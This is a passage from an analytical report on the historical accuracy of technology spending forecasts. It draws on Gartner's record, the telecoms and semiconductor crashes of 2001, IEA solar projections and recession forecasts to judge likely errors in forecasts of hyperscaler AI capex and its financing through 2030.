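Gartner's errors on data-centre equipment followed a different pattern from its errors on the total. From 2013 to 2020 its equipment forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with an average error of −0.8 points. They have been too low every year since 2021, and the last two misses were very large, with log errors of +0.26 for 2024 and +0.19 for 2025. Those are fairly close to the errors of the Wall Street consensus on hyperscaler capex.

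In January 2024, Gartner's John-David Lovelock said that generative AI "won't impact IT spending significantly" (Gartner, 2024). He was nearly right about total spending, which grew 7.7% against a forecast of 6.8%. But Gartner (2025) reported that data-centre spending had risen 39.4%, over five times the forecast rate. IT services grew 5.6% instead of the forecast 8.7%, which partly offset the unexpected data-centre growth in the total. An accurate forecast of a broad market is therefore poor evidence that the same firm can forecast the small part of it that buys AI chips.

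The forecasts for 2026 look like another underestimate. Gartner (2025) first forecast 9.8% growth in total spending. Gartner (2026) raised that to 10.8% in February, and later Gartner releases raised it to 13.5% in April and 14.2% in July. *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the forecast had reached 14.5% by October. Over the same twelve months, Gartner's forecast for data-centre growth rose from 19% to 73.8%. Part of the increase comes from prices, since Gartner says memory prices more than doubled in a year.

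### Restated history and exchange rates

Market forecasts are hard to check because the firm that made the forecast also estimates the outcome and often revises its estimates of earlier years. Gartner (2021) forecast spending of $3.92 trillion for 2021. A year later, Gartner (2022) reported $4.24 trillion, 8% above the forecast. But it also reported growth of 9.0%, which implies that it had raised its estimate for 2020 from $3.69 trillion to about $3.89 trillion. The growth forecast was off by less than three percentage points, and the rest of the apparent error came from the revised 2020 estimate.

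Restatements can lower spending figures as well as raise them. Gartner (2012) put spending in 2011 at $3.66 trillion, while the growth rate in Gartner (2013) implies about $3.55 trillion. Between October 2024 and January 2025, Gartner raised its growth forecast for 2025 but lowered its dollar forecast by about $120 billion. In July 2026, it moved rented computing infrastructure from its services category to a separate one, which reduced reported services spending for 2025 by over $200 billion.

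Growth rates are less affected by this, but Gartner revises them too. Gartner (2023) reported that spending fell by 0.2% in 2022. In January 2024, Gartner put growth in 2023 at 3.3% and described this as only 0.3% up on 2022, which seems to mean that spending grew by 3.0% in 2022. On that figure, 2022 was not a year of decline, and the miss for that year shrinks from 5.3 points to about two. The average miss over the 17 years would then be about 1.5 points instead of 1.7.

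Exchange rates add errors unrelated to demand. Gartner reports worldwide spending in dollars, so a stronger dollar makes foreign spending look smaller. In April 2015 it forecast a 1.3% fall for the year in dollars and 3.1% growth at constant exchange rates. By June, Gartner (2015) had changed these to a 5.5% fall and 2.5% growth. Of the 4.2 points it took off the dollar forecast, only 0.6 reflected weaker demand. The largest error in the table therefore came mostly from failing to predict exchange rates.

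Changes in the dollar's value can also raise forecasts and reported growth. Mission Critical's *Gartner Trims Worldwide IT Spending Growth Forecast to 3.9 Percent for 2010* reports that Gartner cut its 2010 forecast from 5.3% in April to 3.9%. Gartner later cut it to 3.2%, but spending grew 5.4%. Thomas reports that the weaker dollar accounted for 1.6 points of the final 2.2-point increase. Prickett Morgan (2017), in *Mixed Results For IT Spending Forecasts*, noted that Gartner raised its forecast in 2017 from 1.4% to 2.4%, again mostly because of the dollar. For 2011, Forrester estimated growth at 9.7% in dollars and 6.7% in local currencies, a gap larger than Gartner's average forecast error.

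Gartner (2016) also correctly forecast, after spending fell in 2015, that spending wouldn't pass its 2014 level until 2019. By Gartner's figures, spending was $3.73 trillion in 2014, $3.65 trillion in 2018 and $3.74 trillion in 2019. Some of that precision must be luck, because there were restatements of 3–5% in between and the dollar's value changed.

Currency matters less for AI hardware because the main chip suppliers and buyers mostly deal in dollars, but restatement matters more because the category is new and firms are still deciding what belongs in it. To score a forecast later, a modeler should save the whole table, including the base-year estimate, on the day it appears.

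### Whether buyers' intentions inflate forecasts

Chapple, in *IT market forecasting is dangerously broken*, argues that forecasts are too optimistic because most analyst firms rely on what buyers say they expect to spend, and buyers often don't follow through. Other firms listen to vendors who privately encourage them to forecast more growth. Chapple cites Chad Huston, a forecaster of IT services, who sorted service companies into ten groups by their financial reports and found that no group was growing more than 5% a year. Some analyst firms nevertheless forecast about 7% for the whole sector.

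Chapple was promoting a webinar and gives no systematic comparison, and the charge doesn't fit every firm. Gartner says it analyses sales by more than a thousand vendors. That is a sound way to measure the present market, but forecasting next year's growth also requires some judgement about buyers.

Gartner's record gives the criticism some support, at least for services. Its start-of-year forecasts for IT services were too high in ten of the 16 years from 2010 to 2025, by 1.7 points on average. In 2025 it forecast growth of 9.0%, but actual growth was 6.4%. For the second year running, it had forecast too much spending on services and far too little on data centres.

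Thousands of companies buy IT services, and a manager who intends to start a project can lose the budget for it or find that it takes longer than planned. Executives in the AI boom were likewise too confident about how soon their companies would adopt AI. But a handful of hyperscalers buy most AI servers, and they have spent more than they said they would. Because buyers can spend either less or more than they say they will, it helps to know whether a buyer needs someone else's approval or already has the money and wants to move faster than a rival.

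### Famous misses and scored forecasts

The best-known technology forecasting errors are much larger than any in Gartner's table. Around 1980, AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey how many mobile phones there would be in 2000. In the usual telling, McKinsey answered 900,000. The United States alone had about 109 million subscribers by then, 120 times the forecast, for a log error of +4.8. Accounts disagree on whether the forecast covered the United States or the world, so most people who repeat the story probably haven't checked it.

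By contrast, the Swedish telecoms equipment maker Ericsson overestimated. In 2010 it predicted 50 billion connected devices by 2020, but the research firm IoT Analytics later counted about 22 billion, including phones and computers, for a log error of −0.8. Ericsson sold the networks those devices would use, so it had an obvious interest in predicting a large number.

A forecaster can also repeat the same mistake for years. The International Energy Agency's main scenarios long showed annual solar panel installations staying roughly flat, while actual installations kept rising. The agency objects that these were scenarios based on existing policies, not forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts, as people now do with banks' scenarios for AI spending.

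IDC's misses in the 1990s were smaller but better documented. Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?* reviewed the briefing notes IDC and Gartner had given clients a few years earlier. In 1996 IDC forecast that shipments of NetWare, Novell's server operating system, would grow 25% in 1997. They fell 9.4%, a log error of −0.32. IDC had seen that Microsoft's rival system, Windows NT, was catching up, but expected it to stay 150,000 units behind. NT overtook NetWare that year. IDC also forecast world semiconductor sales of $300 billion in 1998, but sales were about $125 billion after the Asian financial crisis.

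Famous misses like these are a biased sample. People retell forecasts that were absurdly wrong, not ones that were 5% off. They also prefer stories whose outcome everyone knows, so they more often retell underestimates of products that succeeded than confident forecasts for products that disappeared. The anecdotes therefore can't show how often forecasts fail, or whether they are more often too low or too high, but they do show how large an error can be when a market is new. Under the formula for a one-off error in spending, even McKinsey's 120-fold miss would move a forecast date by only about two years.

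Measuring how often forecasts succeed requires collecting them before looking at the outcomes. Gartner did this internally in 1997 with 400 planning assumptions it had given clients in 1992, and judged 71% of them accurate, according to Computerworld. The rate was 73% for platforms and operating systems and 68% for business applications and their development. The similar rates are reassuring, but Gartner was assessing its own forecasts, and a firm can raise its score by predicting things that nobody doubts. Gartner had also warned in 1996 that over half of the vendors in the market would close or be taken over within five years, which gave little help to a customer assessing a particular vendor.

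Independent assessments exist for other kinds of technology forecast. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had a panel rate 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications were right. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti had experts use public information to assess predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Accuracy was high overall, and clearly better for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects.

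*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast were related to its accuracy. Only the forecast's method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts that used quantitative methods and those with short horizons were the most accurate. Experts were better at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. The forecasts were about as likely to put an event too early as too late, so the sample does not support the idea that technology forecasters are always too optimistic.

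These scores are only partly relevant to spending forecasts. A prediction that a technology will exist can be right even when the forecast of its market is wrong by a factor of ten. Computing predictions score well partly because hardware improved steadily for decades, and hardware budgets have no comparable record. Spending forecasts probably also become less accurate over longer horizons, since more can change in ten years than in one.

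### What companies plan and what they spend

Economists have compared firms' investment plans with their later spending since the 1940s, using much larger samples than are available for market-research forecasts. Friend and Bronfenbrenner (1955), in *Plant and Equipment Programs and Their Realization*, used an American government survey of firms' planned spending on buildings and machinery. Individual firms often missed their plans by a wide margin, but total spending came close to the total planned because the overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out.

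The errors in individual firms' plans cancelled out because the sample had many firms with different problems. Errors cancel much less in a sum over only five hyperscalers, all of which are responding to the same demand for AI. Their combined guidance should therefore be less reliable than the survey evidence on national investment would suggest.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics routinely compares firms' expected capital spending with what they actually spend. It asks firms about each financial year's spending seven times, starting about five months before the year begins and finishing after it has ended. It publishes realisation ratios, which are actual spending divided by the spending firms expected at each stage. The logarithm of a realisation ratio is the log error of that expectation.

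The ratios for the first estimates are usually above one because firms tend to report projects they have already approved and leave out purchases they haven't yet thought about, such as replacements for equipment that breaks during the year. Users of the survey multiply the early estimates by an average of past ratios to correct for this. The method works as long as firms keep under-reporting by about the same amount, and it fails when a boom or a slump changes how many of the planned projects go ahead.

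Hyperscalers' guidance has erred in the same direction. Early-2025 guidance from Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was too low by a log error of 0.21. Some of that error would be unsurprising even in a quiet industry, so not all of it should be attributed to AI. In the short run, spending plans usually cover purchases a company has already decided to make, so guidance should not be treated as a promise that companies will struggle to keep.

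Investment plans can still share the errors of the profit forecasts behind them. Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2016), in *Expectations and Investment*, studied a quarterly survey of American chief financial officers. The officers' expectations of earnings growth explained both planned and actual investment well, even after allowing for standard measures such as a firm's stock-market value. But their errors were predictable from past earnings, because they expected too much growth after good results and too little after bad ones.

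A plan can predict next year's spending accurately and still be a mistake. If executives overestimate future earnings, their companies carry out the plan anyway, and the error appears only when profits disappoint and they cut the next plan. A forecaster who checks guidance only against spending would find it accurate until the year of the cut. The accuracy of one-year guidance is therefore weak evidence about spending in the fifth year of a boom.

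### What stock analysts get wrong

Analysts' capex forecasts have attracted less research than their earnings forecasts. *An Empirical Analysis of Analysts' Capital Expenditure Forecasts* (Choi, Hann and colleagues, 2020) found that the forecasts contain useful information, and that firms with capex forecasts tend to invest more efficiently, with less over- and underinvestment. This may be because published forecasts make wasteful spending easier for shareholders to notice, or because analysts choose to cover better-run firms.

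A forecast can be informative and still be biased. If it were always 20% too low, it would still separate the heavy spenders from the light ones, and investors could learn a good deal from its revisions. But a timeline model needs a level as well as a growth rate, so the 20% error would matter. The study is a reason not to discard analysts' capex forecasts, but it doesn't show that anyone should use them without adjustment.

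The best evidence on forecasts several years ahead concerns analysts' estimates of each company's earnings growth over the next three to five years. In *Expectations and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (1996), La Porta sorted American shares by these estimates and found that those with the highest expected growth later returned much less than those with the lowest. Investors had apparently paid high prices for the first group because they expected growth that didn't happen.

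Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, repeated the exercise with data from 1981 to 2015. The tenth of shares with the highest expected growth returned about 3% a year, and the tenth with the lowest returned about 15%. The high-growth group was more volatile than the others, so lower risk does not seem to explain its low returns. The forecasts of its growth were also much too high.

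Bordalo and colleagues argue that analysts exaggerate a real pattern. Fast-growing companies do include more future giants than slow-growing ones, so a run of good results is a reason to raise a forecast. But future giants are rare even among fast growers, and analysts behave as if they were common, so they raise their forecasts too far.

The hyperscalers are favoured companies in 2026, and some of them are past examples of the rare company that becomes a giant. This doesn't establish that long-range forecasts of their capex are too high. Analysts have greatly underestimated their capex so far, and the consensus for 2028 to 2030 is nearly flat, so it doesn't exaggerate the recent trend. The earnings evidence applies more directly to forecasts that assume AI revenue will keep growing fast enough to pay for ever larger budgets. If that revenue falls short, executives will cut their spending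 plans.

The bias in earnings forecasts can even change direction within a year. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, found that analysts start out too optimistic about a year's earnings and cut their estimates until, just before the announcement, they are slightly too low. The pattern was strongest when the company or its executives were about to sell shares, since shares usually sell for more after a company beats expectations. Executives therefore have reason to encourage low earnings estimates, even though investors want high earnings. For capex, whether executives have reason to encourage low or high estimates depends on whether investors favor more spending at the time.

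### Testing whether forecasters adjust too slowly

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed a simple test for whether forecasters react to news by the right amount. It uses two forecasts of the same outcome, an earlier one and a later one:

> outcome − later forecast = α + β × (later forecast − earlier forecast) + noise

The left side is the forecast error, and the bracket on the right is the revision. If forecasters use all the news they have, the revision shouldn't help predict the error, and β is zero. A positive β means forecasters adjust too little, because upward revisions are followed by outcomes that are higher still, while a negative β means they adjust too much.

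Suppose analysts forecast 20% growth, then raise the forecast to 30%, and growth turns out to be 35%. The revision is +10 points and the error is +5 points. In another year they start at 20%, cut the forecast to 14%, and growth is 11%, so the revision is −6 and the error is −3. In both years the error is half the revision, so β is 0.5. The analysts moved two-thirds of the way to the right answer each time. Someone who knew this could improve the analysts' next forecast by adding half of the latest revision to it. If growth had instead been 26% in the first year and 16.4% in the second, the errors would be −4 and +2.4, and β would be −0.4.

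α measures constant bias. In the example with β of 0.5, α is zero because the analysts were too low in the good year and too high in the bad one. If they had been another two points too low each time, α would be 2 and β would still be 0.5. The test can therefore separate steady caution from slow reaction, with enough data from both good and bad years. A forecaster who keeps missing turns and catching up late will usually have a positive β.

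Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the test to professional forecasts of American inflation and got a β of about 1.2. In their model of how forecasters absorb information, this means the average forecast reflects a little under half of the news at each revision. Bordalo and colleagues found the reverse for analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth, where upward revisions predicted growth below the forecast.

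In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer found that individual forecasters often overreact to their own information, while the average of their forecasts reacts too little. The average moves slowly because each forecaster sees only part of the news. A positive β for a consensus forecast therefore doesn't mean that every analyst underreacts.

Gartner's releases allow a rough version of the test because some of them, such as Gartner (2014) and Gartner (2017), include the previous quarter's forecast. Burt (2010), in *IT Spending in 2010 to Grow 4.6 Percent*, gives the earlier forecast for 2010, and Gartner (2024) gives the one for 2025. The table shows forecast growth in per cent, and revisions and errors in percentage points.

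| Year | Earlier forecast | Start-of-year forecast | Revision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2.3 | 0.5 | −1.8 | −5.1 |
| 2010 | 3.3 | 4.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| 2011 | 3.5 | 5.1 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| 2013 | 3.8 | 4.2 | +0.4 | −3.8 |
| 2014 | 3.6 | 3.1 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| 2017 | 3.0 | 2.7 | −0.3 | +1.1 |
| 2023 | 5.1 | 2.4 | −2.7 | +0.9 |
| 2024 | 8.0 | 6.8 | −1.2 | +0.9 |
| 2025 | 9.3 | 9.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

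A straight line through these nine points has a slope of about +0.46, with a standard error of 0.62, so Gartner could have been adjusting too little, correctly, or even slightly too much. Without 2009, the slope is about zero. Gartner's revisions seem to have been roughly the right size except in that year's severe recession, when they were far too small.

Exchange rates also distort the result. A temporary swing in the dollar changes the forecast but not the outcome, which looks like overreaction even if Gartner judged demand perfectly. Random noise in the later forecast also looks like overreaction, because that forecast appears on both sides of the equation with opposite signs. A modeler who runs the test on AI capex should use forecasts in a consistent currency for a fixed list of companies. The test would certainly give a positive slope for the years since 2023, but those years contain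 no downturn.

### How the bias varies with issuer and horizon

The anecdotes and the large samples agree most closely about turning points. IDC missed the collapse of NetWare and Gartner missed the recession of 2009, although both had correctly identified the direction of change. The executives in Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer's survey projected recent results too far into the future. Over short horizons, forecasters mostly get the direction right but underestimate the size of a large change.

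In the larger records, whether forecasts run high or low on average depends on who issued them, and the anecdotes are no guide to this. Companies' own plans for the coming year tend to be slightly low, because they omit purchases that nobody has approved yet. Market-research firms' forecasts for broad markets tend to be slightly high, at least in Gartner's case, because bad years turn out worse than the forecasts allow for. Equity analysts' forecasts of favoured companies' earnings are much too high beyond about three years. A vendor such as Ericsson has an extra reason to forecast high at any horizon, because it has something to sell.

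None of this evidence directly covers multi-year capex forecasts for a few very large companies. The surveys of investment plans look only about a year ahead, the long-horizon research concerns earnings, and Gartner's totals combine spending by millions of buyers. A modeler can reasonably expect next year's guidance to be a little low. The older record doesn't show whether projections for 2030 will be too low or too high, because forecasters tend to predict a return to normal, which is too low if the boom lasts and too high if it ends in a slump.

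## How forecasts behaved when past investment booms turned

In late 2000, brokers expected telecoms companies to spend about 20% more the next year, and the chip industry expected its sales to grow by about as much. Instead, telecoms spending and chip sales both fell by between a fifth and a third, and forecasters needed roughly a year to catch up. The International Energy Agency (IEA), by contrast, repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power for decades.

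### Telecoms, 1996 to 2003

In April 1998 a US Department of Commerce white paper stated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. In *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko traced the number to UUNET, then one of the largest carriers of internet traffic. In a reply, *Re* (2010), he explained that UUNET's executives had mostly meant the capacity of their own network. Other people repeated the number as though it measured traffic on the whole internet.

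During the boom, while working at AT&T Labs, Odlyzko had also estimated how fast internet traffic was really growing. *Internet growth* reports that traffic on American backbones, the main long-distance links, had roughly doubled each year since early 1997. It had doubled every three or four months for a while in 1995 and 1996, and people kept quoting that rate after growth slowed. Some arithmetic would have exposed the mistake. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17-million-fold. Each of 500 million users would then have been sending or receiving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock, when most had modems with a top speed of 28,000.

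Carriers built networks for the false growth rate. In late 2000 the head of Level 3, a new fibre company, cited it to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre couldn't meet demand. Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that long-distance fibre capacity grew about 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while demand grew about fourfold. The miles of fibre grew only fivefold, and the remaining factor of 100 came from equipment that sent more wavelengths of light down each strand.

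Carriers also applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the entire network. In 1997 the internet used 10% of long-distance bandwidth. Voice calls and business data lines used 45% each, with voice growing 10% a year and data lines 40%. If internet traffic doubled every year, the whole network would grow about fourfold in four years, which may be how Odlyzko reached that estimate. Doubling every 100 days would have meant 25,000-fold growth in internet traffic over those four years instead of 16-fold, a log error of −7.4.

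Cheaper capacity didn't create much extra demand either, at least on the one link Odlyzko examined closely. The Swiss academic network tripled the capacity of its congested transatlantic link at the end of 1998. Traffic briefly grew faster, then returned to its usual growth rate, which averaged 88% a year from 1996 to 2001. A similar glut could develop in AI if chips and algorithms improve faster than people find uses for them, though demand for computing may respond more to price than Swiss academic traffic did.

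Analysts' spending forecasts were much less extreme than the traffic claim, but still badly wrong. IT World Canada reported in late 2000 that UBS Warburg and JP Morgan both expected spending to grow about 20% in 2001, after 35% in 2000. The research firm Infonetics expected the largest American carriers to spend 54% more in 2001 and another 40% more in 2002. A few analysts predicted growth of only 3–5%, which JP Morgan thought "extremely conservative" because carriers would have had to abandon their plans for large national networks for growth to be that low.

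The consultancy RHK estimated that capex by North American fixed-line carriers fell 28%, from $92 billion in 2000 to about $66 billion in 2001, according to Lightwave's *North American service-provider capital expenditures to rebound in 2003* (2002). Three months later, RHK had revised these figures to $97 billion and $77 billion, a fall of 21%, according to Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures* (2002). It now expected $46–51 billion for 2002, roughly half the 2000 level, whereas Infonetics' growth rates implied that capex would more than double over the two years. That is a log error of about −1.5, although the largest carriers probably cut less than the newcomers that went bankrupt.

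Three quarters into 2001, the Yankee Group still hadn't noticed the fall in carrier spending. It thought carriers were on track to spend nearly as much as in 2000, according to Lightwave's *Customer demand promotes carrier wireline spending, says Yankee Group*. It relied on what 17 carriers had already spent, which was a poor guide because carriers had signed two- and three-year contracts to complete their networks and kept paying after they could see demand slowing. RHK adjusted more quickly but still too little. In February 2002 it expected capex to fall another 20% that year, and by May it expected a fall of about 37%. It first predicted a rebound in 2003, but IT World Canada reports another RHK forecast from 2002 that put the start of the recovery in 2004.

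A better estimate of internet traffic might not have corrected the brokers' forecasts. JP Morgan had worked with McKinsey on a study that put traffic growth close to 100% a year, much as Odlyzko did, yet the bank was among the firms that expected capex to rise 20%. Funding tightened first. By late 2000, investors wanted evidence of profits before they would fund new carriers, some of which were already laying off staff.

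### Semiconductors in 2001 and 2002

The chip industry's forecasts were no more accurate than the telecoms analysts', despite better data. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, which then represented 68 chipmakers, used their figures to forecast growth of 20.3% in 2001, according to Computable. The Semiconductor Industry Association forecast 22%. The association had predicted sales of $205 billion for 2000, close to the actual total of $204 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001).

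By February 2001 the SIA's president thought growth could slip to 10%, with a rebound late in the second quarter. In May the research firm Dataquest cut its forecast for the fourth time in a few months, to a 17% fall (Semiconductor Business News, *Worldwide chip sales to fall 17% in 2001, says Dataquest*, 2001). That month WSTS forecast a 14% fall for the year, which it had revised to 32% by October (The Register, *World chip sales down 32% during 2001*, 2001). The October forecast was correct, but WSTS made it when the year was almost over.

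The table compares forecasts for both industries with the outcomes. The range for telecoms reflects RHK's two counts.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Year forecast | Forecast growth | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS Warburg, JP Morgan (telecoms) | Late 2000 | 2001 | 20% | −21% to −28% | −0.41 to −0.51 |
| Infonetics (telecoms) | Late 2000 | 2001 | 54% | −21% to −28% | −0.66 to −0.76 |
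| SIA (chips) | Late 2000 | 2001 | 22% | −32% | −0.58 |
| WSTS (chips) | Late 2000 | 2001 | 20.3% | −32% | −0.57 |
| SIA (chips) | February 2001 | 2001 | 10% | −32% | −0.48 |
| WSTS (chips) | May 2001 | 2001 | −14% | −32% | −0.23 |
| Dataquest (chips) | May 2001 | 2001 | −17% | −32% | −0.20 |
| WSTS (chips) | October 2001 | 2001 | −32% | −32% | 0.00 |
| WSTS (chips) | Autumn 2001 | 2002 | 2.6% | 1.3% | −0.01 |
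| Semico (chips) | May 2002 | 2002 | 17% | 1.3% | −0.14 |

The errors for 2001 are larger than the consensus errors in the AI boom, which were about 0.3 in the other direction. They also weaken the case for using suppliers' orders as an early indicator, even though TSMC's sales predicted 2026 better than analysts did. Chipmakers in 2000 knew exactly what they had sold, but their sales overstated demand because computer makers had bought more chips than they needed. Computer makers then spent early 2001 using up the extra stock.

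After the crash, forecasters disagreed about the recovery, and those who had missed the fall were too quick to predict a return to the growth they were used to. WSTS predicted 2.6% growth for 2002, according to Tech Monitor, and Vision Systems Design gives the outcome as 1.3%. Vision Systems Design's *Semico lowers 2002 chip forecast to 6%* reports that the research firm Semico cut its growth forecast from 17% to 6% in September. In November 2002 the SIA forecast 19.8% growth for 2003, and by June it had cut that to 10.1%.

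The memory chip market had an earlier downturn in the 1990s. CIOL's *Gazing into the crystal ball, it’s big business* describes a Dataquest forecast made when people were talking of a trillion-dollar chip market by 2005. The market turned within 30 days of the forecast, and memory prices fell from $70 to $8 in a few months. CIOL blames the forecasters' customers, who want growth for their presentations and won't pay as much for predictions of disaster. That may explain the general optimism, but the forecast that the SIA's members got for 2001 was very inaccurate even though they had every reason to want an accurate one.

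### The cloud pause of 2023 and the long rise of solar

A fall in spending doesn't always lead to a slump. In Vanguard's series, hyperscaler capex grew 35% in 2021 and 21% in 2022, then slipped from $159 billion to $154 billion in 2023. A forecaster who repeated the 2022 growth rate for 2023 would have been too high by a log error of 0.23, about half the brokers' error on telecoms. Spending then rose 56% in 2024. A forecaster who expected a telecoms-style collapse and predicted even a second 3% fall would have been too low by 0.48. The recovery was harder to foresee than the pause, and the analysts who expected 20% growth in 2024 underestimated it too.

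Solar power shows that a cautious forecaster can be wrong for years. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the IEA's main scenario that year had annual installations falling steadily to about 90 gigawatts in 2035. The world added over 600 gigawatts in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. The scenario implied a little more than 90 gigawatts for 2025, so the log error is roughly +1.8, larger than any in the table above.

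*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA raised the starting point of its forecast every year to match the latest installations, then drew nearly the same flat line from the new level. Analysts of AI capex have done something similar since 2023, raising their forecasts for the current year and the next while still projecting a plateau after that. These yearly corrections keep the error in next year's forecast tolerable, but they don't make a forecast seven years ahead more accurate.

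A study of every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found that the agency's projections of overall energy demand were largely accurate but its projections of solar growth were far too low. Gartner's record shows the same split between total IT spending and data centres. Both organisations seem to have modelled a large, slow market well and applied the same assumptions to a small part of it that was growing much faster.

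The IEA's defence that its scenarios assume existing policies is partly fair, since governments kept introducing new ones, but it has had many chances to account for that pattern. Its 2025 outlook again keeps annual solar additions near the current level, averaging 540–650 gigawatts to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Additions could level off this time, since China installed more than half of the 2025 total and its developers rushed to finish projects before subsidy rules changed in the middle of the year. Solar growth will have to stop at some point, and the IEA's forecast will then look prescient even though it has predicted the same plateau all along.

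### Forecasting recessions

Economists have tested forecasts of turning points on a much larger sample than technology markets offer. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) collected consensus forecasts of GDP growth in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as any year in which output fell, and found 153 in 1,306 country-years, or about 12%.

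The consensus forecast missed 148 of the 153 recessions in April of the year before they occurred, 139 that October, 69 the following April, and 35 in October of the recession year. The average growth forecast was 5.9 percentage points too high in the first April and 2.0 points too high a year later. Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were almost identical, so a modeler would have gained little by combining the two. In a separate count of IMF forecasts, quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2019), the economist Brigden found that since 1988 the fund had never predicted a rich country's recession more than a few months ahead.

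These numbers make economists look worse than they are, because growth is more likely than recession in any single year, as it was when Gartner played down a recession in January 2020. The way they revise their forecasts is more damaging. An and colleagues found that forecasters typically sensed trouble by the middle of the year before a recession but cut their forecasts by too little each time, so one cut usually followed another. They also adjusted too little in booms, and in years of unusually fast growth their forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low in December.

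The sample is large enough to rule out bad luck as the explanation for this failure to foresee a change of regime. It also suggests that the rare warnings deserve attention. Consensus forecasts made in April predicted a recession for the following year only 13 times, and five of those recessions happened. That 38% success rate is three times the ordinary frequency of recessions, but 13 cases are few, and all five successes were in the group of recessions that An and colleagues date to the Great Recession or later.

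### How often booms reverse

The technology cases give a rough estimate of how often spending falls by at least a fifth in a year. The telecoms and chip cases cover 1996 to 2003, and the solar and cloud computing cases cover about 2018 to 2026, for a total of 17 years. Spending on telecoms and chips collapsed together in 2001, so the two collapses count as one event. One event in 17 years works out to about 6% a year.

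The sample is extremely weak. Even if the years were independent draws, a 90% confidence interval would run from 0.3% to 25%. The cases are also famous for their outcomes, telecoms for its crash and solar for avoiding one, and another writer could get a different rate by choosing railways or video games. Adding the years from 2009 to 2017, when Gartner's totals never fell by close to a fifth, would reduce the frequency to about 4%. However, most of those were not boom years, and the risk of a collapse is presumably higher when spending has just tripled. Milder falls are more common. Including pauses like the one in 2023 would at least double the 6%, and output fell in 12% of An and colleagues' country-years.

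An annual probability of 5–15% seems reasonable for a sharp reversal in AI spending, with 10% as a central figure. This is a judgement and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. At 10% a year, the chance of at least one reversal between 2027 and 2030 is about 34%, and at the ends of the range it is 19% and 48%. For a timeline model, how quickly spending recovers matters more than the fall itself, because a one-year dip delays the timeline by months and a long stagnation can delay it by years. Cloud spending recovered within a year, whereas RHK expected telecoms spending to take about four years to regain its 2001 level.

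### When capex overtook cash flow

The telecoms carriers ran out of outside funding, so it matters how the hyperscalers pay for their chips. Until 2026 they paid mostly from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before any investment. Epoch AI's trends had capital spending growing 70% a year and operating cash flow growing 23%, so spending was projected to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. That estimate counted cash payments for property and equipment at the five largest hyperscalers and left out finance leases. Changing the starting date of the cash-flow trend moved the projected crossing by about a quarter either way.

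Capital spending at the same five companies overtook their operating cash flow at the forecast time. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that they spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 and brought in $542.9 billion from operations. A year earlier, they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. Their capital spending had never before exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011.

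Capex exceeded operating cash flow at Alphabet and Meta well before Epoch AI's trend lines projected. The trend lines put the crossing in early 2027 for Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. Alphabet's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time since it listed in 2004, according to Wealth Professional's *Big Tech's AI spending clouds the earnings picture*. Meta's turned negative a quarter later. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, gives third-quarter free cash flow of −$33.5 billion for Amazon, −$9.1 billion for Alphabet, −$2.1 billion for Meta and +$18.6 billion for Microsoft. Alphabet's deficit included a one-off European fine of $5.2 billion, but it would have had a deficit without the fine.

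In the third quarter, the four companies' cash capex was 108% higher than a year earlier, while their operating cash flow was only 10.4% higher, according to 赵. Their combined free cash flow was $62 billion over the 12 months to September, down from $151 billion over the 12 months to June, Fitzgerald calculates, and another drop of that size would make it negative.

So far the companies have kept spending and found the money elsewhere. The five cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion over nine months. Alphabet raised about $12 billion by selling shares and $29 billion by borrowing, and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first dollar bonds since 2017. Amazon's chief executive told investors, "We can fund this plan." The crossing marked the end of self-financed growth, but none of the four big spenders responded by planning to spend less in 2027.

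Suppose capex and operating cash flow are both about $750 billion in 2026 and then follow Epoch AI's trends. The companies would need about $350 billion of outside money in 2027, $1 trillion in 2028 and $4.5 trillion in 2030. If capex instead followed the consensus forecast, which is nearly flat after 2027, they would need about $180 billion in 2027 and almost nothing by 2029. The consensus plateau is therefore close to what the companies could fund themselves. If cash flow grew only 10% a year, as in the third quarter, even the consensus path would require borrowing every year to 2030.

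### Whether the financing is fragile

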